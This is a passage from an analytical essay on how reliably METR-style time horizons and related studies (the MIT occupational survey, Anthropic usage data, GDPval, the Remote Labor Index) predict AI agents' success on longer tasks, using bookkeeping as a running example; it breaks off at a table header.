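METR's human times are uncertain. METR usually has about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian note. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the horizon estimates and found that it widened their confidence intervals by only 14%. Systematic error would matter more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

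METR's average also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them more than six hours. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. The omission biases horizons in the opposite direction to the problem of context, and its effect is much smaller than a fivefold gap.

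Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. That makes sense, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that varied with task length would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look too short relative to short ones, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

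Estimating all the human times takes less work than measuring them. *WeirdML time horizons* asked language models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores on a set of machine-learning tasks. It put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure but still inside METR's interval, and found that horizons had doubled about every five months since GPT-4. Both analyses found rapid growth despite using different tasks and sources for the human times, which is encouraging. But if the models' time estimates are compressed, as Claude's were for software tickets, horizons actually grew faster.

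### Which work, and who marks it

METR has also measured horizons in several other fields and reports similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons, so a single figure can't cover both programming and bookkeeping. In some fields, a horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian note that when Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR looked at questions about videos in 2025, they found only a low correlation between how long a person took and whether a model succeeded. Researchers can always fit a logistic curve to such data and read a horizon off it, but if the curve is nearly flat, the result depends mostly on noise.

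A simple check for any new field is to look at how steeply success falls with task length before quoting a horizon. No METR-style horizon for bookkeeping has passed this check. The figures in this section's bookkeeping examples are based on the software curve and only illustrate the arithmetic.

The way tasks are scored could matter as much as the field. METR's suite relies on automatic scoring, which is fast and consistent but only catches what the scoring program checks for. METR also ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and had people review the code. According to METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025), the code often passed every test but very rarely passed the review. Similarly, in bookkeeping, an auditor would reject accounts that list a new van under office supplies, even if they passed an automatic check that debits equal credits.

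Newer models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. This result doesn't give a shorter horizon, because the standard tests whether work is acceptable rather than how long a task a model can finish. But it shows that a model can be ahead on benchmarks and still produce work that a particular employer wouldn't accept.

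Using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own research tasks, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures are projections from Epoch's capabilities index, not METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the projection. Some may also come from differences in who was timed. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own staff, who know the code, then METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers would account for much of the gap. Messier tasks and stricter marking could plausibly explain the remaining factor of about two to seven.

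### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from which questions each student got right. They then related difficulty to the time humans take, using a curve that could have any shape as long as it never fell.

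The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis changes estimates of current horizons very little. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

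The flat stretch matters more for ranking tasks. Plenty of office work takes between 2 and 30 minutes, such as answering a supplier's query, drafting a payment reminder or checking an expense claim. If the flat stretch exists there too, sorting those tasks by length would barely help predict which ones agents can do, though length would still separate them from the year-end close. Whether it does is unknown, because all 228 tasks come from METR's software suite. The result is also a reason for caution about longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond about 30 hours, where METR's older suite stopped. The week-long horizons in the November update depend on that part of the curve.

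After rescaling, the new model's ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than the new model's own horizons do. METR's horizons therefore seem to rank AI models well, even where their values in minutes are misleading.

### Running time and job share

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a person takes, as timed by METR, not how long an agent can work. METR says an agent typically finishes the tasks it succeeds at several times faster than a person would, partly because it can often write code in one go and has less to look up. An agent that ran for a week on a task a person could do in an hour wouldn't have a longer horizon as a result.

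A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do every task under 12 hours in a job, or any particular share of the job. That share depends on how the working week divides between tasks, which the horizon doesn't measure. Even if no task in a bookkeeper's week took longer than 12 hours, an agent with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks could still be poor at bookkeeping, and it couldn't do physical tasks such as taking cash to the bank.

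The agent would also get some of the short tasks wrong. Success on a two-minute task is 97% on Opus 4.6's curve. A clerk who gave such an agent all 60 of a day's invoices could expect about two mistakes, probably on the same kinds of invoice each day. Unless the firm already knows which kinds those are, somebody has to check all 60.

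## Finding out why long tasks fail

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but plotting success rate against task length doesn't show why. A bookkeeper's year-end close takes longer than preparing an invoice, but it also has more steps that build on earlier ones, slower feedback, and more questions that only a colleague can answer. A firm can get more out of an agent by breaking up the work if the dependent steps cause the failures, but this won't help much if the unanswered questions do. In that case, ranking jobs by task length will also rank some of them incorrectly.

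### Steps that depend on each other

A task's coherence requirement is how much its steps depend on earlier ones and so can't be done separately. METR's example of a thousand one-hour maths problems has almost none, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

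Bookkeeping includes both kinds of work. Assigning account codes to 500 invoices is like the maths problems. Finding out why a trial balance is $40 out is more like debugging, because correcting one error may expose another.

### How small errors compound

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting all *n* steps right is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, that is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. If an agent with the same accuracy coded 500 separate invoices, it would get about 495 right.

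In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a model can complete ln *s*/ln *p* steps at a success rate *s*. At 50% success, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete 693. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly, since a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes that length ten times greater.

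In the model, agents never repair their mistakes. Suppose instead that an agent catches and fixes a share *c* of them before they do any harm. The chance that a step does lasting damage then falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The table shows the effect for an agent with *p* = 0.99.

| Mistakes repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 8% |
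| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Repairing nine in ten mistakes helps an agent as much as making a tenth as many. Some bookkeeping checks make mistakes easier to find. For example, a bank reconciliation will reveal a missing payment, but not one recorded under the wrong category.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, counting minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves every time the task grows by a fixed amount, like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope. That amount is the agent's half-life, *h*, and it equals the 50% horizon:

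success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do a one-day task can't necessarily be relied on to finish a two-day task.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own, while needing one number per agent instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The people METR timed did better than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time at that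 length. That could mean people recover from mistakes better than agents do, or only that METR's data combined people of different ability.

A constant failure rate also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about ten times shorter.

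Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*), in which *λ* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1. Agents' values of *k* clustered around 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. With *k* = 0.6, the 99% horizon is roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant rate. Ord considers such high-reliability horizons deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

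### Repeating a task and lengthening it

If an agent's failure rate fell as it worked, an agent that got through the first hour of a long task would be less likely to fail in the second. But the same curve can appear even if the agent's failure rate never changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Its average success is about 75% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on 100-minute tasks and 44% on 200-minute tasks. The failure rate seems to fall steeply, although it is constant within every task, because the agent already fails almost all the tasks with the shorter half-life when they last 100 minutes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

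Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, a falling, constant or rising failure rate within tasks could each produce METR's curve. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which it is.

Repeated runs can help show why long tasks fail. Under a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to complete a ten-minute task four times in a row as a forty-minute task once. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, provided that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. The horizon for four straight successes should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents are evidently more likely to complete a task four times in a row than to complete a task four times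 as long.

We would expect this if the coherence requirement matters, but there are other explanations. Longer tasks may be harder from the first minute, or runs may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task, such as shared infrastructure. Zhao's reanalysis found no evidence of a falling failure rate in any version. Given several assumptions, it suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data. The evidence for a rising rate was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

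### Experiments on long execution

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways, so experiments that change only a task's length are more informative. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right by turn 15. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

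Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' conversation history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with a fully correct history, models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that a longer context does some harm by itself. This effect nearly disappeared in very large models. But the more errors the history contained, the worse all the models did on the next turn, including the very large ones. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and also found it in more realistic tests, including WebShop, a simulated online shop.

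Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier history helped models that don't reason first, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. In the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one lasting mistake per 10,000 steps. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, and few tasks of that length have thousands of steps as easy as adding two numbers. Slips in carrying out a known plan therefore probably explain few of GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks. It seems more likely that GPT-5 chose the wrong plan or didn't notice that its plan had stopped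 working.

Zhao tested whether the opening steps of a task become harder when the task is longer. Each problem was a chain of small sums in which every answer fed into the next. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task and in 573 (72%) when another 24 followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 32 percentage points less often when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

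The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the first model's loss, even though they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and for about half of the second model's loss. Asking for the second 24 steps as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, brought the error rate back down to that of a short task.

Zhao also made the steps independent by writing out each sum in full. Success on the first 24 sums was then almost perfect when the model received only those, and 3.6 points lower when it received 48. A firm that combines adjacent tasks in one request may therefore lose some accuracy even when the tasks are unrelated. The dependent chain lost more than the independent sums in percentage points but less on the log-odds scale, so the comparison was inconclusive.

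These are small models doing arithmetic, without tools, so the sizes of the effects won't carry over to agents doing office work. Separating the causes still helps in interpreting more realistic tests. A model that fails AccountingBench, for example, could be failing because of its own earlier errors or because of the growing number of records.

### What the slope could mean

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the MIT study that found a much flatter curve than METR's, derives a link between the slope and the number of dependent steps.

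1. A task of length *T* has *N* = *N*₀*T*^*γ* dependent steps. If *γ* is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many. If *γ* is close to 0, it has hardly any more.
2. A model can take *B* such steps before its first fatal mistake. *B* varies between attempts, and its logarithm (base 10) follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with centre *μ* and spread *σ*.
3. The model succeeds if *B* is at least *N*. The log-odds of success are therefore (*μ* − log₁₀ *N*₀)/*σ* − (*γ*/*σ*) log₁₀ *T*.

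The slope is −*γ*/*σ*, so the curve is steeper if longer tasks have many more dependent steps or if the model's staying power is more predictable. A better model has a higher *μ*, which raises the curve without changing its slope.

The slope for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks is −1.37. If the number of dependent steps grows in proportion to task length (*γ* = 1), *σ* must be 0.73. With the same *σ*, the MIT study's slope of −0.27 gives a *γ* of 0.2, so a task ten times as long would have only about 1.6 times as many dependent steps. On this reading, long office tasks such as the year-end close are mostly collections of loosely connected parts and resemble debugging less than they appear to.

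The derivation can't establish that conclusion, which would matter a great deal for predicting automation. Nobody counted the steps, and the slope gives only the ratio of *γ* to *σ*. A wide mix of occupations or inconsistent grading could also flatten the curve by making *σ* larger. The survey also put all the necessary information into each prompt and left out work that involves editing files or exchanges with other people, which probably removed many of the dependent steps. The MIT researchers present the derivation as one possible explanation and say their results don't rely on it.

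### Goals, feedback and other people

Long tasks also tend to have less clear goals, slower feedback and more people involved. METR's suite mostly leaves these features out, as Understanding AI points out.

Feedback is the hardest of these to separate from length, because it determines how many mistakes an agent can repair. In the table above, the bottom row might represent an agent that learns of its errors at once, and the top row one that learns of them at the end of the year. The gap between the rows is 9 percentage points on a 10-step task and 60 on a 500-step task, so slow feedback should make the curve steeper. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 63 agent runs, they noticed that newer models adapted better to mistakes but still struggled without clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

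Feedback matters during training too. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths because a program can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That difficulty could help explain the poor results on METR's tasks that require a lot of judgement, and it would affect short tasks as well as long ones.

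An unclear goal can also make an agent fail at a task of any length. A bookkeeper might need only ten minutes to "sort out the supplier account", but an agent could fail because it doesn't know that the supplier has agreed to a discount. Unclear goals should therefore lower success rates at every length more than they steepen the decline from short tasks to long ones. But if long tasks usually have less clear goals, a chart of success against length can't separate the effect of unclear goals from the effect of length.

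The data include almost no tasks that depend on other people. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks that people do require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project without any help, or would need the feedback a manager usually gives.

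The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such causes within METR's suite by testing whether task features other than length help predict success. Almost none did. The exception was whether a task needs only known approaches, which was barely significant on one measure. This somewhat supports length as a predictor, but the post suggests that the suite may be too narrow to show the differences.

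### A practical check

A firm or researcher can test these explanations by holding task length fixed and changing one feature at a time. For a two-hour bookkeeping task, the versions might look like this:

| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | List every difference between the ledger and the March bank statement | Sort out the March bank account |
| Feedback | The remaining difference appears after each correction | No totals appear until the end |
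| Other people | Every document is in the folder | A colleague has one of the invoices and the agent must ask for it |
| Coherence | Twelve unrelated accounts, one month each | One account over twelve months, each starting from the last balance |

Each agent should attempt both versions of the same task several times, because comparing different tasks would bring back the problem of some being harder than others. Zhao's 100 problems with eight runs each are a reasonable model. For the coherence test, the agent should receive the twelve unrelated accounts one at a time, so that the effect of prompt length isn't mistaken for the effect of dependence. An attempt should count as a success only if all twelve are right, so that both versions are held to the same strict standard.

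People have to do both versions too. Vague instructions slow down both people and agents, so the harder version may take a person three hours instead of two. It would then be a longer task by METR's definition, and the test would no longer hold length fixed. Shortening the harder version until the human times match would fix this.

If success drops when only the goal is made less clear or the feedback slower, that feature explains at least part of the apparent effect of length. Repeating the test with twenty-minute and two-day tasks would show whether the feature lowers success about equally at both lengths or makes it fall faster as tasks get longer. If success still falls with length when the goal is clear and feedback is immediate, dependent steps or the amount of material are more likely causes.

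Those two causes are a reason to test one more version, in which a bookkeeper approves each month's balance before the agent starts the next month with a fresh context. If the agent then does as well as it does on separate months, the firm can treat the year's accounts as twelve shorter tasks, each of which a bookkeeper has to review.

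## Checking whether length predicts success in ordinary work

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a program scores them. To predict which jobs agents automate first, task length also has to predict success in ordinary work, such as writing a care plan or a letter to a late-paying customer. The largest test of this is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the survey that produced the shallow slope of −0.27. The research group MIT FutureTech released the survey's latest version in July 2026.

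### How the survey worked

The MIT researchers started with O*NET's 18,786 tasks and had GPT-4 pick those where a language model could save a worker more than 10% of the time. That left 11,768 tasks, or 63%, and removed most physical work. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for each task, with all the information needed to do it. The researchers gave these scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each model wrote one text reply of no more than 700 words.

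In one scenario, the task is to prepare three separate restaurant bills from a list of what a party of five ordered, with a happy-hour discount and different tax rates for food and alcohol. A worker estimated that this would take five minutes. In another, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A worker estimated that designing it would take a week.

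The judges were US workers, recruited online, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker first confirmed that the scenario was realistic and representative of the task, then rated five models' replies from 1 to 9 and reported how long the task takes. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the replies. A 7 means the reply is minimally sufficient and a manager could use it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

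The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times. They ended up with 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. They count a score of 7 or above as a success. Replies scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 50% and 9 in 27%.

### A shallow slope

When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, compared with −0.27 for their own survey data. For a model that succeeds half the time, making the task ten times longer would lower the success rate to 43% with the survey's slope and 25% with METR's. The next table compares the survey's fitted curve with one that starts at the same success rate for five-minute tasks but has METR's slope.

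| Task length | Success in the survey | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 21% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 11% |

Knowing only a task's length would barely help a firm predict whether a particular reply would be usable. The regression's pseudo-R², which measures how much knowing the length improves predictions of individual ratings, is about 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The decline in success as tasks get longer becomes regular only when the researchers average over many tasks of similar length.

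The slope also depends on the kind of work. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each of the 22 broad O*NET job families in their data. In 11 of them, the slope was negative and statistically distinguishable from zero, ranging from −0.14 to −0.39. The table shows a selection.

| Job family | Average task length | Usable replies | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 66% | −0.39 |
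| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 56% | −0.29 |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 56% | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 13.7 hours | 56% | −0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 64% | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 65% | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 50% | 0.07 (not significant) |

Legal work and healthcare practitioners were the two families without a significant slope. Legal work had only 600 ratings, so its true slope could easily be as steep as the overall figure, but healthcare practitioners had 5,235 ratings, enough to make a slope of −0.27 very unlikely.

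Bookkeepers belong to office and administrative support, where the slope is −0.14. At that slope, making one of their tasks a hundred times longer would lower success only from 64% to 57%, even though that is the difference between answering a supplier's query and spending several days on the year-end close.

Some of the overall decline arises because occupations with longer tasks also tend to have lower success rates. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation shrinks the slope from −0.24 to −0.17. Models produced usable replies 55–56% of the time in the four job families whose tasks average more than 16 hours, compared with 65–68% in the four whose tasks average under three hours. This is modest support for ranking jobs by task length. However, the families with short tasks include cooks, drivers and care workers, and the survey covers only the parts of their jobs that a model can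 do in text.

### Waves and tides

The survey's title refers to two ways that AI could improve. If the curve is steep, each new generation of models goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success on a band of tasks, which the researchers call a crashing wave. If the curve is shallow, success rises a little on tasks of every length, like a tide.

Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, and the slopes for the two groups were almost identical (−0.27 and −0.28). On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models, by contrast, had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, which gave them a somewhat steeper slope (−0.32 against −0.23).

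The researchers calculated that the length of task a model can do at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's trend mostly because the slope is shallow. When success barely falls with length, a small improvement greatly increases the time horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%. The log-odds of success for the best models rose by about 0.41 a year. On a steeper curve, with a slope of −1.08, the same improvement would double the time horizon only every nine or ten months. For this reason, the researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

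### Why METR's curve is steeper

METR's slope of −1.08 is shallower than the roughly −2 implied by its published horizons for individual agents, presumably because the MIT researchers pooled agents of very different ability, which flattens a curve. Pooling can't explain the survey's result, though, because when the researchers fitted a curve to each of their models separately, few were much steeper than the pooled curve, and all were far shallower than METR's.

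They also rule out the survey's lack of very short tasks as the explanation for its flatter curve. METR's suite includes tasks that take a person a few seconds, which agents nearly always get right, and these could make METR's curve steeper. But removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99.

The age of the models isn't a good explanation either. The METR data in the comparison also come from older models, and the survey's slope hardly changed between model generations. The survey can't show whether the agents of late 2026 have the same slope.

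Errors in the workers' time estimates are harder to dismiss. Random error in a measure of length makes any relation with length look weaker. The researchers simulated this effect and concluded that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, which they consider implausible. They accept that the errors may have flattened the slope somewhat.

The simulation may understate how much estimation error flattens the slope, because it adds error to the workers' estimates as though they were correct. In Anthropic's comparison of software tickets, developers' forecasts correlated at 0.67 with tracked time on a logarithmic scale. If the survey's workers did no better, the measured slope would be about 45% of the true one (0.67 squared), so a true slope of −1.08 would be measured as −0.49.

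Wrong verdicts would flatten the curve further. If a fifth of all verdicts were wrong at random, a true success rate of 90% would look like 74%, and one of 10% would look like 26%. The MIT researchers expect noisy ratings to do little harm, but experts disagree a lot about this kind of work. In *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that experts comparing the same work agreed 71% of the time, roughly what we would expect if each were wrong a little under a fifth of the time. With a fifth of verdicts wrong, the slope of −0.49 would shrink further, to about −0.29, almost exactly the slope the survey found.

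Both error rates are guesses, and workers may well know how long their own tasks take better than developers can predict how long a new ticket will take. Still, two moderate sources of error could together account for most of the gap.

The format of the survey is another possible cause. A METR agent works through many steps with tools, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. In the survey, a model wrote one short reply whether the task took a person five minutes or a week, and 84% of replies were under 600 words. GPT-5 had instructions to write scenarios that someone could answer well in three pages. The leadership programme might take a specialist a week, but the model only had to describe a design for it, so the week may measure a much bigger job than the one the model did.

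The MIT researchers argue that the 700-word limit would, if anything, have hurt models on long tasks and so made the slope steeper. That is true if workers marked replies down for lacking detail. But if they judged each reply by what could fit in 700 words, the limit made long tasks easier.

Mistakes may also be easier to find in short tasks. In the restaurant scenario, one model put the full $6 for a discounted plate of calamari on each of two bills instead of splitting it between them, and the worker who judged the reply noticed the error. A leadership programme has no single correct answer, so a worker could easily miss a flaw that would only show up months later.

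Self-contained prompts can't explain the gap by themselves, because METR's tasks also come with full instructions. Both curves therefore leave out the effort of working out what a job requires. The survey excludes file editing and exchanges with other people, which may matter more, since those steps could be what makes many long office tasks hard.

The researchers find the nature of the work the most promising explanation for the survey's flatter curve. METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, such as finding a particular bug, while many of the survey's are open-ended. The difference can't simply be between software and other fields, since the survey's slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only −0.29. That points to the format, marking or open-endedness of the scenarios, but the survey doesn't separate their effects.

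### What happens in real use

Data from real use avoid some of these problems, because people actually wanted the tasks done. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), a January report on how people use Claude, analysed a million chat conversations and a million transcripts from the API, which firms use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed.

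In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's 50% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in Anthropic's sample, was about two hours at the time. The API figures imply a slope of very roughly −0.5, though the value depends on the typical task lengths within the two groups. This slope is between the survey's and METR's, but it is weak evidence about work outside software, since 52% of the API tasks were in computing and mathematics.

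In the chat data, the success rate fell so slowly as tasks got longer that the line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. That number is an extrapolation. It doesn't mean Claude could do 19 hours of work unaided, because in a chat a person can split a long job into pieces and correct each one before moving on. The API transcripts mostly lack this help, because Anthropic could only analyse each request and its reply separately.

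How well the person does this matters too. In *Learning curves*, a follow-up from March, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had used Claude for at least six months with newer users. The experienced users succeeded about three percentage points more often on the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who get poor results may stop using it.

The bigger problem with usage data is that people choose which jobs to give Claude. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten long jobs, of which Claude could complete three. If she tries only the four that look most promising, and these include the three Claude can complete, the data will show 75% success on long jobs instead of 30%. She may give Claude all her short jobs, since a failure wastes only a minute. The data would then overstate success on long jobs but not on short ones, and success would appear to fall less with length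 than it really does.

The bias could also run the other way. A long job saves more time if it works, so a user might try one that Claude will probably fail, which would make the curve look steeper. Anthropic acknowledges that expected savings and the effort of setting up a task both affect what people try. The success rates alone don't show which effect is larger. A better model might not raise them, because users may give it harder work.

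The way people use Claude has also changed since these data were collected. By June, sessions increasingly consisted of long-running agentic tasks (Anthropic, 2026). The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and the Cowork app, but only one user prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A chat horizon from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people give Claude a whole job.

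### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving every model the same set of tasks. OpenAI's GDPval does this with 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In the subset of 220 tasks that human experts graded, the median task takes five hours and the longest takes 100. The experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

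Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues show this breakdown only in a chart and give no slope to compare with −0.27. The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

The decline is good evidence that length matters in office work, but the measure differs from the MIT survey's. A professional who spends 40 hours on a task will often produce more polished work than one who spends an hour. A model might therefore lose more often on long tasks because the professional's work is better, even if its own is still usable. Other experts who reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of these losing pieces bad or worse.

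GDPval's prompts also include nearly everything the model needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote them without details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, shortening them to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled to work out the missing context. The work required was the same, so the drop had little to do with task length.

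*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses 240 whole freelance projects, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's experts did.

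In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Agents went from almost never succeeding on freelance projects to succeeding on two in five in 13 months, which a freelancer might reasonably call a wave. But that rise doesn't show how steeply success falls as projects get longer, because success can rise quickly at any slope if models improve fast enough. Measuring the slope would require comparing short projects with long ones, and the overall score combines them.

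If price is a rough stand-in for hours, the prices of the completed projects are weak evidence that long projects are harder. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. However, it completed only about six, and their average price of nearly $290 was below the overall average of $633 but above the median of $200, so the difference could easily be chance.

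The type of project had a clearer effect. In 2025, agents succeeded mainly on audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. They often failed at architecture, games and other work that an agent has to look at or try out to check. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Long projects give an agent more chances to make such mistakes, but an agent that can't watch its own video will fail at short videos too.

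### How much length explains

The best scores of 2025 on the three tests of set tasks were very far apart.

| Test | Task length | Standard for success | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
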